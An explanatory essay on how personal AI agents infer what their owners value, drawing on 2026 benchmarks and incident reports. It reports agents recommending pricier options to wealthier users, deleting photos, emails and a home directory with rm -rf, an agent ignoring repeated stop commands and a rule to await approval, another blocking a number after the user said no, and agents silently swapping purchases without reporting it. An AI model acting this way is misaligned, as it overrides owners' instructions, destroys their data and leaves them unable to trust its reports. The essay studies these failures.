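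Jiang and colleagues tested preferences that change, such as those of a user who likes vegetarian recipes and later wants high-protein meals for a new fitness routine. Accuracy was 35.4% for changing preferences and 40.1% for stable ones. The margin of error on the first figure is more than 10 points, so the gap only hints that change causes difficulty. Google's own list suggests this more strongly. According to the list, Gemini may recommend a steakhouse a week after a user has said that she doesn't usually eat steak.

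### Why

The golf photos differ from the tickets because the man was at the golf course and chose to go there repeatedly. The standard formula for implicit feedback, with its usual setting, would turn 300 photos into a confidence of 12,001 that he likes golf.

If the son is holding the club in nearly every picture, and the receipts are for junior lessons and small gloves, the father is probably a spectator. But he could still love golf and have taught his son to play. The only record of why he goes may be a remark to a friend.

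Woodward suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf". This would stop it recommending golf clubs, but it wouldn't explain why the father goes to the golf course. An agent that stored only that sentence might later offer to delete hundreds of golf photos, or suggest that he skip a tournament to get some rest. A short explanation, such as "I go because my son plays", would prevent all these mistakes.

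### Guesses from the type of person

When the records don't settle a question, a language model can fall back on what people of a certain kind usually like. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues gave their invented users some preferences labeled as fitting the stereotype for their background, some as going against it, and some as neutral. They checked these labels by showing a model each preference by itself and asking what sort of person would hold it.

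The models were right about 48.9% of the stereotypical preferences, 41.6% of the neutral ones and 33.0% of those that went against stereotype. The gap between the first and last figures is well outside the margins of error. The team had removed questions that a model could answer without the conversation history, so the stereotype alone should not have been enough to answer those that remained. But a history also reveals someone's job, age and background, and the models probably used these to guess preferences they had failed to infer from the rest of the history.

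People who differ from their type have the most to gain from an agent that reads their own records. An assistant that knew only that a man was a retired accountant would serve him reasonably well if he liked quiet evenings, but not if he went to techno festivals.

### Dearer options for wealthier users

In September 2026, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues showed in *Et Tu, Brute?* how this kind of guess can affect a person's spending. They ran 325,000 trials in which an agent recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or PhD programmes in computer science. Each category had a fixed list of 200 options and their prices. Flights, for instance, cost between $91 and $883.

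The team invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five attributes with two options each: finances (well off or in trouble), job level (senior professional or entry-level), health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every wealthy Alex therefore had a poorer counterpart who was the same in the other four respects. Both made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The agent chose what to look up about Alex, then recommended five options. The team compared the average prices of these options.

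Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users in every area where they gave enough valid answers. The table shows the gap between the two groups for five of the models when those models could look up all five attributes.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too many invented options |
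| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Even among wealthy users, models from different companies tended to raise prices for the same people, probably because the models had learned similar ideas about what rich people buy.

**Neutral requests.** If Alex says only that he has a meeting in Chicago, a price gap between recommendations for richer and poorer users may be defensible. Richer travellers may well want a more comfortable seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the more expensive recommendations made anyone worse off. But compared with recommendations made without personal information, those for wealthy users rose by 36 percentile points in the price ranking, while those for poorer users fell by only about 2, which could be chance. A defender of the agents would have to argue that the standard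 recommendations already suited people in financial trouble and were much too cheap for everyone else.

The agents tended to show poorer users fully funded PhD programmes and wealthier users higher-ranked ones. Poorer users can lose from this too, because a brilliant student with no money might want to see both.

The defence fails when Alex asks for the cheapest option, because he has said what he wants. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. An average over five flights will always be higher than the cheapest fare, but that applies equally to both groups. In one trial, an agent found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the list included a $91 seat. The models rarely mentioned weighing anything against price.

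The gap was much smaller for the other two models the team reports in detail, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. So the model with the largest gap overall mostly followed the instruction when it was clear. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that some agents take "cheapest" to mean cheapest among the things this person would consider. A price limit in dollars leaves less room for interpretation and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

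The team also withheld one attribute at a time. Withholding the financial attribute nearly removed the gap on flights, which fell from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. Withholding any of the others mostly left the gap in place, and sometimes widened it. Without Alex's employment information, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, probably because the model gave more weight to the remaining financial information.

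Blocking a profile field doesn't hide the information from an agent that can read it in the person's email. When agents had only Alex's inbox, the flight gap was still, on average, about a third as large as with the profile.

All the users were invented, and each was clearly rich or poor, which probably exaggerates the effect. Real mailboxes also contain old bookings, and someone's last ten flights would be far better evidence of where she likes to sit than a letter about her pension. An agent that gave those bookings priority might treat a frugal millionaire correctly. The behaviour also isn't inevitable, since GPT-5-nano looked up the financial information but made little use of it when choosing flights.

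### Whether it matters now

The coffee-shop itinerary is a case of over-personalisation. The agent is right that the owner loves coffee shops, but it has applied that preference to a request where it is at most a detail. Venkatachary calls this "tunnel vision" and gives another example, in which someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks.

Several tests from 2026 measure how often models do this, and their results vary widely. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs sets of facts about invented users with questions to which most of those facts are irrelevant. For half of the 18 models, an irrelevant fact distorted the answers to at least 53% of the questions. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 4%. The team searched for combinations of facts and questions that would cause trouble, and counted a failure if any one of three answers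 went wrong, so these rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. In one recurring mistake, the reverse of the error with the concert tickets, answers attributed the user's own traits to another person the user had asked about.

GPT-5.2 did much worse on *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), in which models write letters to people such as bank officers and tax officials for users whose stored preferences include jokes, emojis and nicknames. GPT-5.2 used 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro used 86%. In one letter to an insurance agent, a model introduced its user as Rambo. Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so forgetting didn't cause the errors. The results may differ from PersistBench's because the memories are of a different kind. "Uses emojis" reads like a standing instruction, unlike a fact about someone's schooling.

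Even people sometimes misjudge whether a preference is relevant to a request. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked human judges and four models whether a stored preference should affect the answer to a request. For instance, a liking for strong rhythms should not affect a search for music to fall asleep to. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, and the models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this. Their figures only partly support that conclusion, because GPT-5 scored 12% but the smallest model scored even lower.

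The best evidence comes from people judging answers to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people each supplied recent ChatGPT queries and a profile drawn from their chats and recent experiences. They then compared pairs of answers in which one answer used the profile.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the one without | About the same |
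|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would really improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use them where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use them whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

On average, giving the model memory of these people did little to improve its answers, and pushing it to use that memory made them worse. The researchers had picked queries for which memory changed the answer substantially, so the figures don't cover the many cases where it changes nothing. The results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2, but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it.

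Ratings like these are noisy. When ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. An agent that treats a single thumbs-down as a settled preference is relying on a judgement its owner might reverse within days.

Automatic judges had a clearer bias towards answers with memory. On pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while two automatic judges chose it 67% and 81% of the time. Many tests of personal agents use a language model to rate how well an answer suits the user. If those models share this bias, the tests reward over-personalisation.

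### Attempts to reduce over-personalisation

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be selective. In BenchPreS, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's misuse of preferences from 86% to 13%, while its use of appropriate ones fell only from 89% to 85%. GPT-5.2's misuse fell from 41% to 22%. But Yoon and colleagues tested only clear cases, such as jokes in a letter to a tax official. Feng and colleagues gave all their models a similar reminder, and the models still ignored few of the irrelevant preferences.

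Another approach is to remove irrelevant memories before the model sees them. Pulipaka and colleagues kept only memories that were close enough in meaning to the question. The strictest setting eliminated the distorted answers, but the models then failed on 97% of the questions that required a memory, up from 20%. Similarity of meaning is a poor test of relevance. A nut allergy isn't similar in meaning to a request for a birthday cake, but it is the most important thing to know when answering that request.

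Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all the memories and sorted them under headings such as health, finance and family. When models could add headings as needed, the rate of distorted answers fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, with no loss of useful memories. The gain is modest, but the method takes almost no extra work. Sorting works least well for a memory that belongs under two headings. A program would probably file Ruth's bulletin under sport, where its connection with her father would be easy to miss.

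In Feng and colleagues' method, a model considers each way of using a preference, predicts how the user would have phrased her request if she had wanted that, and compares the prediction with what she actually wrote. For example, someone who wanted a coffee tour of Australia would probably have mentioned coffee. They report that the method fixed about 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant. On a stricter measure, it handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases. An ordinary prompt did so in 48% of the same cases, which means that much of the improvement didn't depend on the method.

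### Whether reading more corrects these errors

Defenders of behavioural evidence would say that most of the errors in Google's list come from reading too little. They are right about returns and cancellations, since the missing fact is usually in the mailbox. They are often right about gifts and separations too, if the agent thinks to look.

The flight experiment gives them some support, because reading two emails led to worse results than reading the whole inbox, though reading only subject lines was best. With only subject lines, no model showed a significant gap between rich and poor users. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open just two emails and $59 when it had the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from $175 to $91. When limited to two emails, Gemini nearly always opened the two about money, and the rest of the inbox apparently weakened their effect.

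Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between histories of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The extra material was programming and mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether reading more about a person helps. It does suggest, as the team concludes, that the models' difficulty lay in interpreting the clues. A small model they trained on similar questions scored 55% on the multiple-choice test using a 2,000-token summary, while GPT-5-Chat scored 46% using the conversations themselves.

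Knowing more about a user can make a model's over-personalisation worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models with several kinds of memory and scored how well they avoided irrelevant personal references, repetition and flattery. Every kind lowered the scores, by 26% to 61%. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a simple search of past conversations lowered the score by a third. A more elaborate system called MemOS lowered it by half, even though it answered 78% of questions about the user's history correctly, against 49% for the simple search. The models gave more than twice as much attention to the retrieved memories as to the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

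Ruth's agent could run into both problems. If it reads the eulogy, it will have a good reason to leave the swimming-club bulletin alone. It may also mention her father the next time she asks for a pool where her daughter can have lessons.

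## What agents' errors on personal data show

Most of the owners in the tests so far were invented, but agents have also deleted real people's photos, emails and files, as a series of news stories reported in 2026. Whether these cases show that agents don't understand what people care about depends on what went wrong in each one.

Suppose Ruth comes back from lunch and the swimming-club bulletins are gone. At least four different errors could explain it:

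- The agent misjudged what she cared about. It knew the bulletins came from her father's old club and concluded that she wouldn't miss them.
- It misread what the item was, and took the bulletins for advertisements from a gym.
- It lost an instruction. Ruth had told it to suggest deletions and wait, but by the time it reached the bulletins it no longer had that sentence.
- It made an operating mistake. It meant to empty a folder of promotions and emptied a different one.

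Better inference about Ruth would prevent the misjudgement and perhaps the misreading. It would do little to prevent a lost instruction or an operating mistake, since an agent that understood exactly what the bulletins meant to her could still empty the wrong folder.

### Fifteen years of photos

In early February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder that, by his account, held all the photos his wife had taken on her camera in 15 years. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were over 15,000 photos.

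The agent apparently knew it was handling family photos but was wrong about which files its command would affect. In a message quoted by Landymore in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, it wrote that it had been reorganising the photos when its script deleted what it took for a separate, empty folder. That folder was the existing photo collection. The deletion was therefore an operating mistake, although the words "temporary files" make it look as if the agent had misclassified the photos.

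The command was rm -rf, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. It also bypasses the Trash, so Davidov couldn't find the photos there, or at first in iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple's support staff then told him about a feature that restores an earlier state of the account, and he got the photos back.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

Later that month Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her main inbox. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

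This time the agent started deleting Yue's emails. Willison (2026) reproduced her post with a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent issuing a command to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 agent incidents, gives the loss as more than 200 emails. In a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent mentioned both trashing and archiving, so some of the mail stayed in her account.

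Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the session outgrows the model's context window. She believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. But when she asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied that it did, and that it had violated the rule. Her question had just repeated the rule, and a language model can write a fluent confession whether or not it is accurate, so the reply doesn't show that the agent still had the rule while it was deleting.

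Yue isn't certain of the cause either. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

Still, her diagnosis is plausible, because compaction causes this kind of failure in controlled tests. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules, which the models always obeyed while the rules were in view. After compaction, the models broke the rules 30% of the time on average. They broke a rule 38% of the time when the summary dropped it, and never when the summary kept it. If these figures describe the same runs, the summaries dropped the rule nearly four times in five.

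The effect was about eight times as large for an organisation's own policies as for firm safety norms. An owner's wishes are like those policies, because a model can't know that Yue wants to approve deletions unless somebody tells it. This is a problem for the view that the agent should ask, because an answer helps only while the agent retains it.

Yue's case comes closer than the other three to a judgement about value, because the agent chose which emails to remove. It chose by date, which Whittaker and Sidner's findings suggest is a poor guide in the inbox of someone who never files. But Yue's complaint was that the agent deleted the emails without her approval. If it had only suggested the same deletions, as she had asked, a bad choice would have wasted a few minutes of her reading time.

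### A backup and some page numbers

In the summer of 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, published on 7 August, the agent concluded it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran rm -rf to remove it. The command deleted the developer's home directory, which holds a user's documents, settings and most other personal files.

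The cause seems to have been two ways of writing the same folder path. The folder for user accounts is C:\Users in Windows and /c/Users in the Unix-style shell that the agent was apparently using. The agent expected the Windows form and mistook /c/Users for a stray backup it had made. It later explained, "Sorry, typo." This account is based on a Reddit post by the developer, who does not mention getting the files back.

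Asking for a backup is about as clear a sign as an owner can give that files matter, so a failure to see their importance can't explain this accident. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a similar accident with another company's model, in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled in the shorthand for the user's home directory incorrectly and deleted the directory.

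The November case is harder to classify. According to *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Watan, the University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message in which Claude admitted that it had deleted files, including his final syllabus for the autumn 2026 term and his constitutional law notes from 2023, and had not restored them. Claude had found one wrong page reference, between pages 484 and 485, but hadn't made the corrections.

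After Claude deleted files including a professor's law notes, it suggested that he try Dropbox, and he recovered everything from there. In the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, the agent blames its own "carelessness", which is more an apology than an explanation. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that neither the model nor the way it reached the files is public, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a software fault or overly broad permissions.

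An operating mistake still seems the most likely explanation. The task gave the agent no reason to delete anything, and a rule for deleting old files would not have selected the current term's syllabus.

### What the deletions are evidence of

Reports of lost data mostly show operating errors and lost instructions, so they are weak evidence about how well agents infer values. If the accounts are right, two of these four cases were operating errors. Baude's probably was too, and Yue's was probably a lost instruction. The cases don't show that records mislead agents about people, as a critic of the behavioural view might argue, or that reading more of the owner's mail would have prevented the losses, as a defender might.

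Larger collections suggest that such errors are common among reported incidents. Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 72 did harm outside a test or demonstration, and 32 of those involved lost data. The catalogue attributes 25 of the 199 to a wrong target, such as the wrong folder or recipient, 27 to an agent going beyond its task, and 27 to powerful actions that nobody had to confirm. A third of the incidents involved coding agents, so the collection represents programmers' projects better than family computers. It also sorts incidents by security failure, so an agent that deleted letters because it thought their owner had stopped caring about them might be counted only as having gone beyond its task.

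The deletions do show how much harm a wrong label can cause when nobody can undo the action. "Empty folder" and "stray backup" are labels too, and an agent that acts on them with `rm -rf` has no chance to discover that they are wrong. Davidov's wife could have lost irreplaceable photos, which people in Marshall's interviews minded losing far more than music they could download. She and Baude got their files back because copies existed outside the agent's reach.

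Knowing what an owner values could also have helped indirectly. An agent that recognised 15 years of family photos should judge that deleting them by mistake would be a very serious loss, and by Horvitz's rule it would then need to be nearly certain before deleting anything close to them. It could have checked the supposedly empty folder by listing its contents, which would have taken a fraction of a second.

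### Approving a category

Davidov did approve the deletion of temporary Office files, but the question gave him no way to check whether any particular file was one. The agent has already sorted the files by the time it asks, so a user who approves a category has not approved each item in it.

A request that gave the number of files, their total size and a few names would have let him check. Temporary Office files are usually small and few, so most people would have stopped if they had read "15,000 files, oldest from 2011".

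Approving the exact command may not help either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that agent providers declare which tools are destructive and record the user's consent before each use. If Yue's agent had deleted her mail through a dedicated deletion tool, such a record could have shown every email it deleted without approval, but if it had used a general command line, the record would show one unapproved command and not which emails it deleted. Similarly, a person who approves `rm -rf` and a folder name can't tell from the command what is in the folder.

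### Fixes so far

In its guidance for Cowork, Anthropic warns that tools that can change data are riskier than tools that only read it, and recommends human oversight when the stakes are high. Cowork tasks now run in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, and on the owner's computer Claude can reach only the folders she has connected. Anthropic doesn't present this as a response to any of these cases. These limits would reduce the damage if an agent confused one file path with another, but Davidov wanted the agent to organise his wife's files, so he would probably have connected the folder that held the photos.

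OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had already said that the tool was unfinished, and its documentation describes how it summarises older conversation, a process called compaction. After the error, Yue's agent saved a rule to its memory that it must show the plan and get approval before acting. That may not be enough, since Chen counts memory entries among the rules that compaction can drop.

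Chen's remedy is to keep the rule's exact words out of the summarising process, so that they always stay in the agent's context. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests, though Chen also reports cases where it fails. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which includes an experiment with an inbox, offers a program that extracts the conditions a user has attached to a task. Both remedies deal only with instructions the owner has given, so they would not protect Ruth's bulletin, because she never gave an instruction about it.

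### Errors that nobody reports

A mistake becomes a public incident only if somebody notices it, cares enough to describe it, and finds an audience. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of a trade fair in Barcelona. Few people would read a post about a minor error, such as an agent archiving a newsletter.

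Incident databases inherit this bias. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the entry on Davidov's photos, rests on a single news report. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) began with 3,754 records from two public collections and kept 695, leaving out any in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. That is sensible for a study of failures, but it still misses those that never reached a database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates real harm from demonstrations and records how each of its 487 events came to light. Readers can therefore see part of the bias, but the registry can't include events that nobody disclosed.

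The missing errors probably matter most here. An agent has to judge what the owner cares about when it decides what to archive, which messages to put first and what to leave out of a summary. If it leaves an old friend's email out of Ruth's weekly summary, she may never learn it came, and the friend may assume she is busy.

Suppose agents make 10 disastrous deletions in a year and owners report half of them, while the agents also wrongly archive 10,000 messages and owners report one. Deletions would then make up five of the six reports, but only about one in a thousand of the errors.

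*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of agents harming users' files. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% still didn't know. The true share who never notice is surely higher, because every case in the study came to somebody's attention. The most common harmful operation was writing to a file, at 44%. Some agents emptied files or replaced their contents with invented data, which is easy to overlook because the file is still there under its old name. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

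Experiments can find errors that no owner would report. Priyanshu and colleagues, for example, used matched flight requests to find a price gap that no single traveller could have seen. For an inbox, a researcher could show owners a random sample of the messages their agent archived and ask which ones they would have wanted to see.

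## Whether agents can tell when to infer and when to ask

An owner may also never find out that her agent guessed when it should have asked. If Ruth's agent books a table for two because the app suggested two, she may assume she forgot to mention the other guests. A controlled test can catch such guesses because the researcher decides in advance which details the agent can find in the records and which it has to ask about.

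### One person and 130 incomplete requests

The most direct test is *iPrefBench*, from October 2026, in which agents operate a simulated iPhone with 26 apps for an invented person called Jordan Avery. The agent starts with a written log of 3,051 past events, such as orders, messages and workouts, so it doesn't have to search for them. It then receives one of 130 requests that leave something out.

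For example, Jordan asks for a table tomorrow at "my usual restaurant". The log shows which restaurant that is, so the restaurant is an inferable detail. The time and the number of guests are ask-only details, which a language model playing Jordan will supply only if the agent asks. Human reviewers checked how the agent could learn each missing detail. Where the log gave only weak evidence of a habit, they edited it until the habit was clear. Where possible, they set ask-only details to values that differed from the app's defaults, so that an agent was unlikely to get them right by luck.

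The team scored the agents' questions on recall and precision. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that covered a new ask-only detail. Suppose the agent asks Jordan which restaurant to book and how many people are coming. Its recall is 50%, because it asked about the number of guests but not the time. Its precision is also 50%, because the log already showed the restaurant. If it asked about the number of guests again, its precision would fall to 33%.

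| Model | Operations | Inferable details | Ask-only details | Whole tasks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
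| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Operations are steps such as making a reservation, regardless of which restaurant the agent picks. Each task has about five requirements, and an agent fails the task if it misses any of them.

Even Opus 5, the best of the seven, asked about only 44% of what it could not know, despite an instruction to ask rather than guess when a detail mattered and the log left it unclear. The agents' questions were almost always clear and easy to answer, so the agents' weakness was in recognising that they needed to ask.

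Agents also got more ask-only details right than they asked about. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of them and got 39% right. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some guesses succeeded. An agent may therefore not need to ask about everything the records leave out, but these agents evidently couldn't tell which of their guesses were safe.

### Four kinds of error

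*iPrefBench* examined every failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. It sorted the errors about personal details by where the answer was and whether the agent had noticed that there was something to decide.

| | The agent did not notice the choice | The agent noticed and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Only Jordan knew the answer | Silent default | Silent guess |
| The log contained the answer | Missed inference | Wrong inference |

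In one example of a silent default, Jordan asked for a round trip lasting a few days, and the agent accepted the dates the app had already filled in. In an example of a silent guess, Jordan wanted a ride with friends, and the agent assumed a group of no more than four. There were five, so the car was one seat short.

The agent missed an inference when Jordan asked for a Japanese dinner. Jordan usually chooses bar seating at that kind of restaurant, but the agent never considered seating and booked with no preference. It made a wrong inference when Jordan asked it to record "my usual morning workout". It started recording a run, although Jordan had switched from running to cycling over the past month.

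At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's. Qwen's written reasoning often included a discussion of whether to ask, followed by a justification for guessing.

Silent guesses and silent defaults probably need different remedies. A threshold for acting, like the one Horvitz proposed, could prevent a silent guess, because the agent has identified an open question and can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The threshold can't prevent a silent default, because the agent hasn't identified a question. Deleting Ruth's bulletin would be closer to a silent default, because the agent would treat "unread newsletter" as settling the matter, much as it treated the dates in the travel app.

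### When a habit no longer applies

Thirty-four of the tasks make a past habit a poor guide:

- In 11 tasks, the request contradicts the habit. Someone who normally takes the cheapest ride might ask for a premium one for a special trip.
- In 10, the habit has changed. Most of a person's past flights might be in window seats, but the recent ones in aisle seats.
- In 13, the usual choice is unavailable.

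Agents handled personal details worse than usual in the first two groups, though they carried out the operations about as well. In the third group they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent got more of the ask-only details right. With so few tasks in each group, the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, they suggest that agents are more likely to ask when the software blocks them than when the records are out of date or missing the needed information, and a mail program would not block an agent from deleting Ruth's bulletin.

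Agents often failed to consult Jordan even when they were blocked. One was asked to reorder a cream-coloured tumbler, bought a pink one instead, and didn't mention the change in its final report. Another ran ten different searches for a particular steak until it ran out of steps, although Jordan would have accepted a different cut from another shop. A third left Jordan's regular orange chicken out of a weekly grocery order without looking for a substitute or asking.

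### Making agents ask more

The team then tried adding a step before the task began. The agent had to read the request and the log, list what they left open, and ask Jordan about it. For Claude Sonnet 5, this changed the results as follows:

| | Asks only if it chooses to | With the added step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| Inferable details right | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% |
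| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% |

With the added step, Sonnet did better than Opus 5 did without it, but more than half of Sonnet's requests were unnecessary. The percentages imply that Sonnet went from 48 requests for information to 226 and completed 19 more tasks, which is about nine extra requests for each extra success. That many extra requests are worthwhile for booking a flight but not for buying a pint of milk. The weaker Qwen3.8-27B also improved, from 26.2% of tasks to 35.4%, and its precision fell by less, from 70.6% to 60.9%.

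The value of a question also depends on how often the agent can use the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a traveller's seat preference. Suppose asking lowers the traveller's utility by 0.15 and knowing the answer raises it by 0.05 per booking. An agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask, but after four bookings the answer has added 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 lost by asking.

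Wang and colleagues tested this idea on simulated users over 20 tasks. About a third of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused. An agent using a rule based only on the benefit to the current task learned 5% of these preferences, while one using the team's rule, which estimated future use, learned 80%. Asking about every unknown preference was worse than never asking. This suggests that an agent can get more from fewer questions by asking about preferences it is likely to use again. Knowing the number of guests on Friday helps once, but if Ruth told her agent to leave anything from the swimming club alone, the answer could guide it for years.

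### Giving agents more history

*iPrefBench* also varied how much of Jordan's log the agent saw. With no history, Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right. With the 50 events closest in meaning to the request, it got 63%, and with all 3,051 events it did no better. The score on ask-only details hardly changed.

Agents asked fewer questions when they had more history. Some of the questions they dropped were unnecessary, so precision rose. But Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, so it also dropped questions it could not answer from the log. A long record of Jordan's life may have made the agent more likely to treat the information it already had as enough.

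The levelling-off at 50 events may not be a general limit, because the team had made sure that Jordan's habits were clear, and a request for the usual restaurant is close in meaning to past restaurant bookings. Reading more than 50 events could still help when the decisive record looks unrelated to the task, as Ruth's eulogy does.

### Unstated requirements and consent

An April test on simulated Android phones also found that agents asked too little. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents activity logs for four invented people, including a student and a grandmother, and let the agents question a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 11 models, completed about 81% of the tasks with explicit instructions but only 44% of those that depended on personal preferences. The researchers attributed two-thirds of its failures on the personal tasks to asking the user too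 little, and only 2% to misidentifying a preference.

In one failure, the user asked an agent to remove "the clothes that I do not like" from a shopping cart. The log contained too little about the user's taste in clothes, but the agent kept browsing the cart without asking. But asking more questions did not guarantee better results. Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, asked about twice as many questions as Sonnet and completed fewer of the personal tasks.

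*π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer office work for five invented professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. The opening request for each of the 100 tasks left out some requirements, such as a file-naming convention the user had settled on weeks earlier. The agent could meet such a requirement unprompted, ask a specific question about it, or wait until the simulated user brought it up.

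Across nine models, agents met 44–63% of these requirements unprompted and asked the user about another 8–12%. The user had to raise the rest. So when an agent had not met a requirement unprompted, it asked about it only 15–28% of the time. This figure may be slightly too low, because the user offered a missing requirement whenever an agent failed to ask a specific question, and the agent might have asked about it later.

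Past sessions helped the agents anticipate what the user wanted. Without related earlier sessions, the share of requirements that agents either met or asked about fell by 9.5 points on average. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, because the user eventually supplied what was missing. An owner who judged the agent by its finished work would therefore see little difference, even though she had to do more of the work herself.

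Agents can also start things that nobody requested. In 64 of the *KnowU-Bench* tasks, the agent received no instruction and had to choose whether to act, ask for consent or do nothing. Sonnet 4.6 failed about 20 of these, and 60% of the failures were unwarranted actions, while 20% were missed opportunities to help. The same model also asked too little when it had a vague instruction.

Asking for consent protects the user only if the agent accepts a refusal. In one case, a text message arrived from someone called Bob with a new phone number. The agent asked whether it should do anything about the message, and the user said no. The agent then decided the message was spam and blocked the number. In the researchers' comparison of models, the best one stopped after 83% of refusals.

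### Learning when help is wanted

An agent might learn when to speak up from its owner's reactions instead of following a fixed rule. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a desktop assistant that does this. Coco watches the screen, keeps notes in a general user model, and periodically decides whether to offer help. If the user accepts an offer, Coco treats the decision as correct. If the user dismisses it, or later shows signs of having needed help that Coco didn't offer, Coco treats the decision as a mistake and revises its own instructions.

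In a study published in November, ten people used Coco for a week on their own computers. The team scored it with a measure called F1, which here was

F1 = 2 × accepted offers / (2 × accepted offers + rejected offers + requests made while Coco was silent)

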